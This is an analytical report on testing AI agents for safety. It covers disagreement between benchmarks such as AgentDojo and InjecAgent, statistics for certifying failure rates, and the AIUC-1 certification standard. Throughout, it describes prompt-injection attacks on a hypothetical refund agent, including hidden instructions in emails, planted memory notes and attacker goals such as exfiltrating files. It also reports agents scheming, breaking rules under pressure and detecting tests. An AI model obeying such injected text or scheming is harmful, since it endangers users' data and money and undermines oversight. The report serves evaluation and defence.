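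Some of the classifications are open to question. Li and colleagues put AgentDojo among the four benchmarks that run real tools in a container, but Debenedetti and colleagues built its tools as short programs that change invented data, which is closer to a sandbox. Li also decided alone which risks each benchmark covers. Three language models then reviewed those decisions and suggested no change to 99.1% of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this review is no substitute for a second person classifying the benchmarks independently.

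Li and colleagues also argue that realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. They compare unsafe rates of 50–86% on OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools, with 23.9% on ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools. But the ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent in that test, and the OpenAgentSafety figures cover only tasks that gave agents an opportunity to behave unsafely. The two benchmarks also used different tasks. The argument may be right, but a fair test would run the same agents on the same tasks in both kinds of environment.

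### Twelve models on four tests

For the experiment, Li and colleagues used 50 harmful requests from AgentHarm, 50 injection cases from each of five AgentDojo workplaces, and 50 injection cases from InjecAgent. For ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to reach a target, they used published results from 40 scenarios, each in two versions. Llama 4 Maverick could not complete AgentHarm because access to the model was limited, so the main calculation covers eleven models.

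They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the models from safest to least safe on each test and adds up each model's ranks. If the tests agree, the same model always comes first and the same one always comes last, so the totals are far apart. If the tests disagree, high and low ranks cancel out and the totals are close together. W is the actual spread of the totals as a share of the largest possible spread:

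W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here *m* is the number of tests, *n* is the number of models, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total.

Suppose four tests rank three refund agents. If all four put A first, B second and C third, the rank totals are 4, 8 and 12, and Kendall's W = 12 × 32 / (16 × 24) = 1. If two of the tests reverse that order, every total is 8 and W is 0.

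Random rankings produce an average W of 1/*m*, which is 0.25 for four tests. Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, so about 94% of random sets of rankings would agree at least as well as the four benchmarks did. A W that far below the random average is slightly odd. It can happen by luck or because one test tends to rank agents in the opposite order to the others.

### Two tests that barely rank the models

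Ten of the eleven models failed none of the 50 InjecAgent cases, and the eleventh, Grok 4.20, failed one. InjecAgent therefore separates Grok from the rest but does not rank the other ten. Li and colleagues had chosen the stronger of its two attack settings because the weaker one produced almost no successful attacks on most models. Zero failures in 50 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, so the ten models may differ in ways the test was too small to detect.

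AgentHarm has a similar problem. GPT-5.4 scored 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6%, a difference of one task in 50. Apart from Grok, which scored 74%, all the models have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, the ranges that allow for luck in a small sample. Repeating the test with 50 other tasks could change much of their order. Such noise lowers W even when two tests measure the same property.

### A column that is probably upside down

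The largest doubt is about AgentDojo. The table shows six of the twelve models, with percentages rounded as in the paper. A higher percentage is meant to indicate a less safe model. The "if reversed" column shows 100% minus each AgentDojo score.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo, as printed | AgentDojo, if reversed | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
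| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 60% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 92% | 8% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues calculated AgentDojo's attack success rate as 1 − security, which is correct only if "security" means that the agent resisted the attack. In AgentDojo's original paper, however, the "security function" checks whether the attacker's goal has been met. Invariant Labs, which helped develop the benchmark, also explains security as "whether an attacker can achieve their goal". Under that definition, 1 − security is the share of attacks that failed.

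Li and colleagues apparently ran a later version of the benchmark, so the original definition does not settle the matter. Their scripts and fifth workplace match the edition of Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that the UK government hosts. That edition's documentation defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then adds the opposite measure, "targeted attack success rate", in brackets.

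The AgentDojo scores appear to be reversed. As printed, they show that every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while no InjecAgent attack did. Yet the Inspect Evals documentation reports that only 8.5% of AgentDojo attacks worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model than Claude Opus 4.6. The printed scores would also make Grok the safest of the eleven models on AgentDojo, though it is the least safe on the other three tests. Reversing the AgentDojo column removes these oddities.

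Llama 4 Maverick gave in to 42% of InjecAgent's attacks, by far the highest rate, but would have given in to only 8% of AgentDojo's. This may be because Llama often failed to complete the attacker's task in AgentDojo, which requires more steps.

Li and colleagues instead attribute the 100% scores to the models being so capable that they follow every instruction, including the attacker's. They point out that the models rank in similar orders in four of AgentDojo's workplaces. But the rankings would be just as similar if the scoring were reversed in all four. A reversal is therefore likely but not proven. Running one model on a few of the bank's cases and checking whether the attacker received the money would settle the question.

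### What remains of the ranking result

If four tests ranked a set of models identically, reversing just one of the rankings would lower W from 1 to 0.25, the average for four random rankings.

The paper's published scores are enough to recalculate W with the standard correction for ties. The p-values for the recalculated rows are approximate because the usual formula is not exact with so few tests and so many ties.

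| Calculation | Tests | Models | W | Average W for random rankings | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Li and colleagues report it | 4 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Recalculated from the printed scores | 4 | 11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| AgentDojo reversed | 4 | 11 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| AgentDojo reversed, without Grok or InjecAgent | 3 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The printed scores give a W of 0.19 instead of 0.10. Rounding cannot explain the whole difference, because breaking every tie it caused in the way that lowers W most would still give about 0.15. The paper may have treated ties differently. The difference hardly matters for the paper's conclusion, since both values are below the average for random rankings.

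Reversing the AgentDojo ranking matters much more, because the four rankings would then agree clearly better than chance. Part of that agreement comes from Grok, which would be the least safe model on every test. The other ten models all tie on InjecAgent, so removing Grok leaves only three usable tests, and their agreement could easily be due to chance.

The experiment therefore does not settle whether safety rankings agree or are unrelated, but it does show how much a conclusion about twelve models can depend on the definition of one word. The same reversal would change the sign of the strongest correlation between any two of the tests. Li and colleagues found that models with high attack success on AgentDojo tended to break fewer rules on ODCV-Bench, with a rank correlation of −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. With AgentDojo reversed, the correlation would be +0.53, and models that resisted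 injection would also tend to follow the rules. Neither correlation is statistically significant after correcting for the six pairs of tests that the researchers compared.

### Different risks and the same risk

Even a correct W for these four tests would be hard to interpret, because they cover three different risks. AgentHarm covers malicious users, ODCV-Bench covers pressure to meet targets, and the other two cover injection. An agent can refuse a dishonest employee and still obey hidden text in an email, so low agreement, which Li and colleagues treat partly as a sign of a fragmented field, may also reflect real differences between the risks. The shop would want to know about each weakness separately. If only trusted staff can give its agent direct orders but anyone can email it, injection should count for more in its choice.

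Disagreement between tests of the same risk casts doubt on construct validity, the degree to which a metric measures the property it is said to measure. The experiment includes only one such pair, the injection tests AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They are also the most similar pair in design under Li and colleagues' classification, differing on only two of the six axes, realism and the treatment of usefulness. AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench differ on all six. If differences in design explain differences in ranking, as the paper suggests, the two injection tests should agree best. As printed, their rankings directly contradict each other on three leading models. If AgentDojo's ranking is reversed, the tests agree on those three and disagree mainly about Llama.

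A better experiment would change one thing at a time. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) comes closer to this. It tests 13 models from six providers on the same four AgentDojo workplaces and uses identical rules to score two attack surfaces (points where an attack can reach the agent). If the models rank differently on the two surfaces, different scoring rules cannot be the reason.

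### How the set-up changes a score

The same model can also get different scores on two versions of one test. The Inspect Evals documentation compares its own results with those on AgentDojo's original leaderboard.

| Model | Ordinary tasks solved, original | Ordinary tasks solved, Inspect | Attacks that worked, original | Attacks that worked, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 68.8% | 47.7% | 31.4% |
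| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% | 83.3% | 7.3% | 8.5% |

The two models rank in the same order in both versions, but the gap in attack success shrinks from 40 percentage points to 23. A buyer who compared GPT-4o's figure from one version with another agent's figure from the other could easily misjudge the difference. GPT-4o also did its ordinary work about equally well in both versions, so a tester who checked only that would have missed the change.

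Part of the cause may be the software around the model, because Inspect uses its own code to run the agent and call its tools. The mix of cases also changed. AgentDojo's first version paired each of the office suite's 40 user tasks with six attacker goals, while the newer version uses fourteen, which raised the office suite's share of all cases from 240 of 629 (38%) to 560 of 944 (59%). The share from the workplace chat, where 92% of attacks on GPT-4o had worked in the original test, fell from 17% to 11%. This shift can lower the overall average even if the agent behaves the same in every workplace.

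Test results also depend on where the tester puts the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that hidden instructions worked best near the end of a tool's response, with success rates of up to 70% against GPT-4o. For the refund agent, a poisoned sentence at the bottom of an email might work more often than the same sentence at the top.

Larger changes to the software can have larger effects. Li and colleagues describe SafeAgents, a study in which attack success on one benchmark rose from 62.5% for a single agent to 83.7% for a group of agents under a central coordinator. In another study, which measured scheming (an agent covertly pursuing its own aims), removing one tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. Software changes can also affect capability scores, and one such change helped Claude Opus 4.5 achieve its near-perfect result on Princeton University's HAL leaderboard.

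Models can be tested differently even when they all run in the same software. Debenedetti and colleagues gave some Claude models an additional prompt that Anthropic recommended, and gave Llama 3 its own instructions for calling tools because it lacked a built-in method. Identical instructions would have made the comparison more uniform but might have put those models at a disadvantage that a sensible customer would avoid. A tester can compare models under identical conditions or each at its best, and the two approaches may produce different rankings.

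The choice of attacks matters just as much. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) added new attack goals to AgentDojo, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger and emailing personalised phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet, and often got the agent to carry them out. According to the Inspect Evals documentation, the US and UK institutes have also developed stronger, unreleased attacks. A low attack success rate on the public version therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist a more determined attacker.

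Li and colleagues propose that every benchmark should report, among other things, its threat model, the agent's level of authority, the realism of the environment, wrongful refusals, severity and the variation between repeated runs. They also want researchers to agree on a common set of eight to ten benchmarks. Their survey covers 40 benchmarks and five related tools and datasets. Of these 45 entries, 26 lack a basic detail such as the number of tasks or tools. That count may be too high, because the survey's table uses the same dash for "not reported" and "not applicable".

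Those proposals would help the shop compare two vendors that report attack success rates of 7% and 12%. At present, it would first have to ask both vendors which test version, attack wording and software they used. If any of these differed, it would do better to test both agents on its own set of poisoned emails.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have begun working on shared methods for testing agents. In July 2025, an international network of AI safety institutes and similar public bodies published the results of its third joint testing exercise, on agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a web page from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission among the participants.

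Singapore's institute led one of the exercise's two strands, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the other, on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the exercise's aim as better, shared ways of testing agents across different problem areas.

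Singapore AISI says the participants contributed linguistic as well as technical expertise, and that the exercise was meant to lead to a common approach to multilingual safety testing. Such an approach is needed because the benchmarks in Li and colleagues' survey define harm mostly from a Western, English-speaking point of view, and none systematically compares safety across languages or cultures.

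Testing in several languages makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose the refund agent resists the hidden notice in the kettle email in English but obeys it in Kiswahili. The model may be weaker in Kiswahili, or the translator may have made the notice more convincing. If a language model judges the replies, it may also make more mistakes in one language. To tell these causes apart, a second translator could translate the email again, and a Kiswahili speaker could score the same replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Institutes from several countries are well placed to do this, because each can check translations and verdicts in its own languages.

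## How much testing a certificate would need

If the shop tests its agent on poisoned emails of its own and the agent resists them all, the strength of the result depends on how many emails the shop used, and a short calculation gives that strength. Engineers first applied the calculation to aircraft software and driverless cars, and found that some safety claims would take too long to test in practice.

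### From failure-free trials to a failure rate

Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs enough trials that an agent with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

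Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small *p*, *n* is about 3/p. The last column applies each rate to a refund agent that handles 10,000 emails a day.

| Highest failure rate claimed | Failure-free trials required | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |

In the other direction, a perfect record in *n* trials allows a rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 50 trials this is 5.8%, or 580 failures a day. (A two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% between both ends, gives about 7%.)

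The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below the limit. Good systems can also fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A tester who wants to allow one failure needs 473 trials to support the same claim.

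The tester must also decide what counts as a trial. If one email in 1,000 contains hidden instructions, a random sample of 299 emails will probably contain none, so a perfect record provides almost no evidence about prompt injection. To support a claim that at most 1% of attacks succeed, the tester needs 299 emails with hidden instructions and no successful attack. If ten such emails arrive a day, a 1% success rate would still mean one successful attack every ten days. The shop might accept no more than one leaked address a year, or one in 3.65 million emails. Supporting that claim would take about 10.9 million emails without a leak, or three years of traffic.

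### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. They showed that if an observer starts with no useful knowledge of a system and sees it run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

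t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting 10⁹ hours, it would first have to run for 10⁹ hours without failing, which is more than 100,000 years. By the same formula, the refund agent would need 19 days without a failure to have a 95% chance of getting through the twentieth without one.

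Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the 95% calculation to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. But a few million miles could be enough for claims about injuries and crashes, which are much more common. Similarly, a claim about an agent's wrong refunds would need less testing than one about leaked addresses, which are rarer.

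In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the number of years, but the same number of miles would still be needed, and a fleet that size would already be in general use.

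The objection has more force for agents, because a shop can run thousands of copies in a simulated inbox without putting any customer at risk. It could plausibly finish 30,000 trials overnight. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is right.

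### How agents break the assumptions

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the shop writes 30 poisoned emails and runs each ten times. If the agent always resists or always obeys a given email, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent trials, and a perfect record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5%, not 1%. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes this pattern in collections of agent runs, where five attempts at the same booking task succeed or fail together because most of the difficulty lies in the task. Repeated runs can show whether an agent is consistent, but the shop needs different emails to support a claim about the agent's failure rate.

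A failure rate also applies only to one mix of emails, and attackers can change the mix. Suppose one wording in 1,000 tricks the agent. An attacker who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. If they then send that wording repeatedly, the attack success rate could rise from 0.1% to nearly 100% without any change to the agent.

Ordinary use can differ from the test even without an attacker. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. For language models, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which refusal rates shifted by 30–70% once the model's input exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A test with short emails and an empty memory would miss this effect. Zhao, Xu and colleagues note in *AGENT-RISK* (2026) that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested,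 so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

Finally, the rarest failures may do most of the harm. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds $60 in 1% of emails, and in one email in a million it leaks customer data to a stranger, which costs the shop $1 million. The wrong refunds cost an average of $0.60 per email and the leaks cost $1, but a test of 30,000 emails has only a 3% chance of including a leak.

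### Prior evidence, staged release and safety cases

One reply to Kalra and Paddock is that nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which combines road tests with earlier evidence. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. The method then finds the probability distribution that fits this belief and gives the least favourable answer. For a test without failures, their formula reduces to

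confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Here *θ* is the assessor's confidence before testing that the failure rate is at most *ε*, and *p* is the maximum failure rate in the final claim. When *p* is 1% and *ε* is 0.1%, the required number of trials depends heavily on *θ*.

| Earlier confidence in a rate of at most 0.1% | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence in at most 1% |
|---|---|
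| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

This kind of confidence is a probability that the rate is low enough, so the figures are not strictly comparable with 299. But they show that prior evidence saves much testing only if it is already strong, and a vendor's good record may not be strong enough. Under the simplest assumptions in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, a method that has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next. If all ten of a vendor's earlier agents had succeeded, the eleventh would still have a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

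Simple safety mechanisms are a better source of prior confidence, since engineers can verify them by conventional means. In a car, this might be a system that brings it to a safe stop. The shop's equivalent is the $200 cap in the payment tool, which the shop can check without sending the agent thousands of emails.

Another reply is to limit exposure at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness (2014)* gives the example of a new aircraft type. Regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of operation by a small fleet, and that experience then supports operating a larger fleet. The refund agent could follow a similar plan.

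| Failure-free evidence | Rate it supports | Next volume | Expected failures a day, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 test emails | 1% | 100 emails a day | 1 |
| 3,000 live emails, over 30 days | 0.1% | 1,000 a day | 1 |
| 30,000 live emails, over 30 days | 0.01% | 10,000 a day | 1 |

The plan depends on people checking every outcome, on the live emails staying similar, and on the shop leaving the agent unchanged for 60 days.

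*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes releasing a car when its expected safety is acceptable, even though the true risk may be higher, provided that feedback from use rapidly reduces the uncertainty. The public bears the extra risk in the meantime. This seems reasonable for mistaken refunds but less so for leaked addresses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that setting looser requirements at first is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that technical evidence should not be stretched to hide that decision.

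A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can combine these kinds of evidence. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how a safety case written before deployment can supply initial estimates of how often each safeguard works, and how operating data can then update them. In its safety case, the shop might argue that a hidden instruction must first get past the model, and that the cap and the approval step for second refunds then limit the loss. If the approval step failed more often than expected, the shop would know which part of its argument to revise.

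### Statistical certificates for language-model agents

Several papers apply this kind of statistics to language models and agents. *Lumos* (2025), *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) and *AgentAssay* (2026) all use Clopper–Pearson bounds, which extend the calculation above to tests with some failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) allows for mistakes by a language model that judges the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) deals with dangerous tasks that take several steps.

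| Method | What it guarantees, at a chosen confidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| *Lumos* | A bound on how often a specified outcome occurs | Independent samples from a written specification |
| *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* | An upper limit on how often the agent succeeds when misleading tools are present | Misleading tools follow a declared distribution |
| *AgentAssay* | A limited chance of passing an agent that is below the threshold | Independent trials with the same pass rate |
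| *Noisy but Valid* | A limited chance of certifying a system whose failure rate is too high | A correct allowance for the judge's errors |
| Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues | A limit on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task within a set number of attempts | Success rates in the test are at least as high as in deployment |

The guarantees are narrower than the word "certificate" suggests. For example, an upper limit on success can prove that an agent is too weak but not that it is good enough. Small differences in method also change the amount of testing needed. *AgentAssay* uses a two-sided interval in its proof, so a claim of at least 99% success takes 368 runs without a failure, instead of the 299 needed with a one-sided interval. If the judge misses one in five failures but raises no false alarms, the one-sided claim takes 373 runs with no reported failures.

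Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the number of attempts a certificate can allow can depend heavily on whether a model keeps its progress after a failure. They reanalysed a 2024 test in which two Gemini 1.0 models had to pass four milestones in order. Each model started ten times from a prepared state at each milestone and failed all 40 runs. They asked how many attempts a model could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The 40 failures support a limit of 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof) if every failure sends the model back to the start, but only ten if the model keeps its progress.

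The refund agent's memory could help an attacker keep progress in this way. Someone who has planted a false note about head-office approval can fail at the next step and try again the next day without planting the note again.

Comparisons can take even more testing than claims about one agent. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) studied which action an agent should take after a failure. When two actions' success rates differed by 5 to 10 percentage points, certifying the better one would have taken hundreds or thousands of runs per action. In a controlled experiment with a 6-point gap, even 512 runs of each action were almost never enough to certify the better one.

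### What a change does to old evidence

Every calculation so far applies to one version of the agent. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), agent developers can keep the structure of their safety requirements after a model update but must estimate the failure probabilities again from new runs.

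Some old test runs are still useful evidence after a smaller change. In AGENT-RISK, Zhao, Xu and colleagues apply the new rule to each logged run up to the first point where it would act differently from the old one. Suppose the shop lowers the refund cap from $200 to $100 and sends larger claims to a person. Runs with refunds of $100 or less would have gone the same way, and the others would have stopped at a known point, so the shop can learn most of what it needs from the log. But if the payment tool rejects the large refund and lets the agent try again, the agent might issue two refunds of $75, and the old logs can't show how often that would happen.

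The researchers tested two such retry rules in a command-line sandbox. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether either rule was acceptable. They then restored each blocked run from its saved state and continued it. This led to the same decisions as live tests but used half as many agent calls.

The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent does not know about the new rule. A shop that rents its model may be unable to guarantee that nothing else has changed, because the developer can update the model without changing its name. The table applies the same reasoning to common changes.

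| Change to the refund agent | Evidence that may carry over | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Limits enforced in code | All behaviour |
| Reworded instructions | Limits enforced in code | All behaviour, starting with cases the new wording affects |
| New tool | Limits on the existing tools | Uses of the new tool, and old tasks where the agent might now choose it |
| Lower cap, larger claims go to a person | Logged runs, up to the first refund above the new cap | Little, if nothing else has changed |
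| Higher cap | Logged runs that the old cap never affected | Cases that the old cap blocked |

### Annual audits, quarterly retests and monitoring

The 15 models in the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues came from three companies over 26 months, an average of about one model per company every five months. A shop that always switched to its supplier's newest model would therefore be using one that its last annual audit hadn't covered well before the next audit. With quarterly retests, a new model could run for up to three months before anyone tested it.

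The shop may make its own changes more often. If it rewords its instructions every two weeks, an annual test applies to the version in use for two weeks of the year, and quarterly tests apply for about eight.

Continuous monitoring always covers the current version, but only the emails that somebody checks count as trials. The shop's supervisor reads a weekly sample of perhaps 100 emails.

| Highest failure rate claimed | Time needed if the shop checks all 10,000 emails a day | Time needed if it checks 100 a week |
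|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 minutes | 3 weeks |
| 0.1% | 7 hours | 30 weeks |
| 0.01% | 3 days | Nearly 6 years |

With a new version every two weeks, the supervisor would never check enough emails to support even the 1% claim for any one version. Automatic checks can cover far more emails, provided they detect the failures that matter. The log also needs to record the type of failure, because an entry such as "complaint handled wrongly" could mean either a late reply or a leaked address. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously.

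A change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions is a better trigger for retesting than a fixed schedule. The shop could run several hundred different test emails before each release and monitor the new version afterwards. An annual audit would then be useful for checking that the shop does this. Any certificate that quotes a failure rate should name the version the rate applies to.

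## What agent certification schemes examine

AIUC-1, a certification standard written specifically for AI agents, sets no maximum failure rate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched the standard in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the requirements from the 15 July 2026 release in a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The requirements are mainly safeguards, documents and tests that a vendor must have.

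Suppose the shop buys its refund agent from a vendor instead of building it, and the vendor provides a certificate. The certificate's value depends first on what it covers.

### Scope and the six domains

Certification begins with a choice of agent, tools and data. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, objects that the vendor makes this choice, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but the standard does not contain one. A vendor could certify an agent with an order search tool and an email tool, then connect a payment tool that lets it issue refunds. The certificate would be genuine but would not cover those refunds.

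The agent's capabilities also determine which requirements apply. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* gives the example of voice agents, which are tested for voice-specific risks. This account comes from ElevenLabs, a voice AI company and certified vendor. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in all.

| Domain | Requirements | Example for the refund agent | Requirements for outside tests |
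|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data out of another's emails | None |
| Security | 10 | Detect hidden instructions | Attacks, including prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Refuse to give medical advice | Harmful outputs; out-of-scope outputs; risks specific to the customer |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict the refund tool | Invented statements; unauthorised tool calls |
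| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves a change of model | None |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks | None |

Only six of the 51 requirements call for outside tests. A vendor can meet the others with policies, technical safeguards and records. Privacy gets some testing, because the test of tool calls includes attempts to reach restricted data. The Society domain gets less. Its main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the vendor of a refund agent can largely satisfy it with the developer's tests of the model rather than tests of the agent.

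Zeltser warns buyers that documents alone can satisfy the requirements in both the Safety and Society domains. This warning is fair for Society but too strong for Safety, where the July 2026 text has three requirements for outside tests.

### Mandatory and optional safeguards

AIUC's filing gives an example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, and it lists the evidence an assessor would look for.

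| Item | Evidence | The shop's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that restrict the agent to approved tools and check each call | The agent can use only its three tools |
| D003.2 | Rate or transaction limits | The $200 cap |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls | The log |
| D003.4 (supplemental) | Human approval for sensitive actions | A person approves a second refund to the same card |
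| D004.1 | An outside test that attempts unauthorised actions | Emails that try to trigger refunds |

D003.2 uses the word "or", so a lenient auditor might accept the shop's cap alone, which limits the size of each refund but not the number. A strict auditor might also require a rate limit, because the standard's fuller text mentions both rate limits and transaction caps.

Human approval is optional, so the shop cannot assume that a certified agent has an approval step. Some whole requirements are also optional. AIUC's filing lists five: flagging risky outputs for human review, monitoring outputs across risk categories, letting users intervene in real time, running a quality-management system, and documenting how the system works. Limebear counts 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. So two vendors can hold the same certificate even if only one lets the shop's supervisor interrupt a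 payment.

### The numbers in the standard

Almost every number that AIUC-1 contains is a frequency.

| Number | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Every three months | The six kinds of outside test |
| Every three months | Reviews of attack detection, user access and internal decisions |
| Every six months | Review of the laws that apply |
| Plus or minus 10% in test performance | An example of a change that needs formal approval |

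The 10% figure, the only one about performance, is an example of how large an effect a change might have before a named person has to approve it. Whether an agent passes does not depend on this figure.

The text sets no limit on the share of hidden instructions that an agent may obey. It also does not specify the number of test cases or the confidence level, so the calculations that relate failure-free trials to a failure rate cannot be applied. Where the text refers to thresholds, the vendor sets them. For example, each vendor must draw up its own list of risks with severity grades.

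AIUC may apply pass marks that are not in the standard's text. In the refund example, it expects the assessor's report to record the "acceptance criteria", findings, repairs and any retest results. This makes the report much more informative than the certificate. A buyer would need the report to distinguish an agent that obeyed 1% of hidden instructions from one that obeyed 7%.

### Coding agents in the July 2026 release

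B010, one of two requirements in the July 2026 release that deal with the risks of agents that write software, covers the security of generated code. Its mandatory part includes safeguards against common web vulnerabilities, home-made login or encryption code, and risky dependencies. For instance, an agent might check that a software package exists before recommending it, because attackers can register package names that models tend to invent and publish hostile code under them.

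A008 covers passwords, access keys and other secrets. The vendor must scan what users paste in, keep secrets out of generated files, and store users' credentials securely. One suggested method is to fetch a credential only when a tool needs it, so that it never enters the text the model reads. This would also help the refund agent, because a hidden instruction cannot make the agent email out the payment provider's key if the key was never in that text.

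Neither requirement sets a maximum rate of insecure code or leaked keys. B010 has no outside test of its own, although the quarterly test for an agent's particular risks would cover insecure code if the vendor lists it as one. An AIUC-1 certificate for a coding agent therefore shows that safeguards exist, but not how often the agent writes insecure code.

### From gap assessment to renewal

AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman is a manager at Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. The process has four steps after the vendor has settled the scope.

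1. AIUC's team compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. The team helps the vendor to close them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent in tests, looking for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and other failures.
4. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence and reports on whether the agent and the vendor meet the requirements.

Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate. According to AIUC's filing and the audit firm Sensiba, AIUC makes that decision after reviewing the auditor's material.

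The tests are the most distinctive part of the scheme. They can include planted instructions, attempts to get round safety training, and simulated malicious tool calls. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. A vendor whose agent fails a test may still be certified, because the standard expects vendors to track and repair the weaknesses that tests find, for example by assigning each one to someone with a deadline based on its severity.

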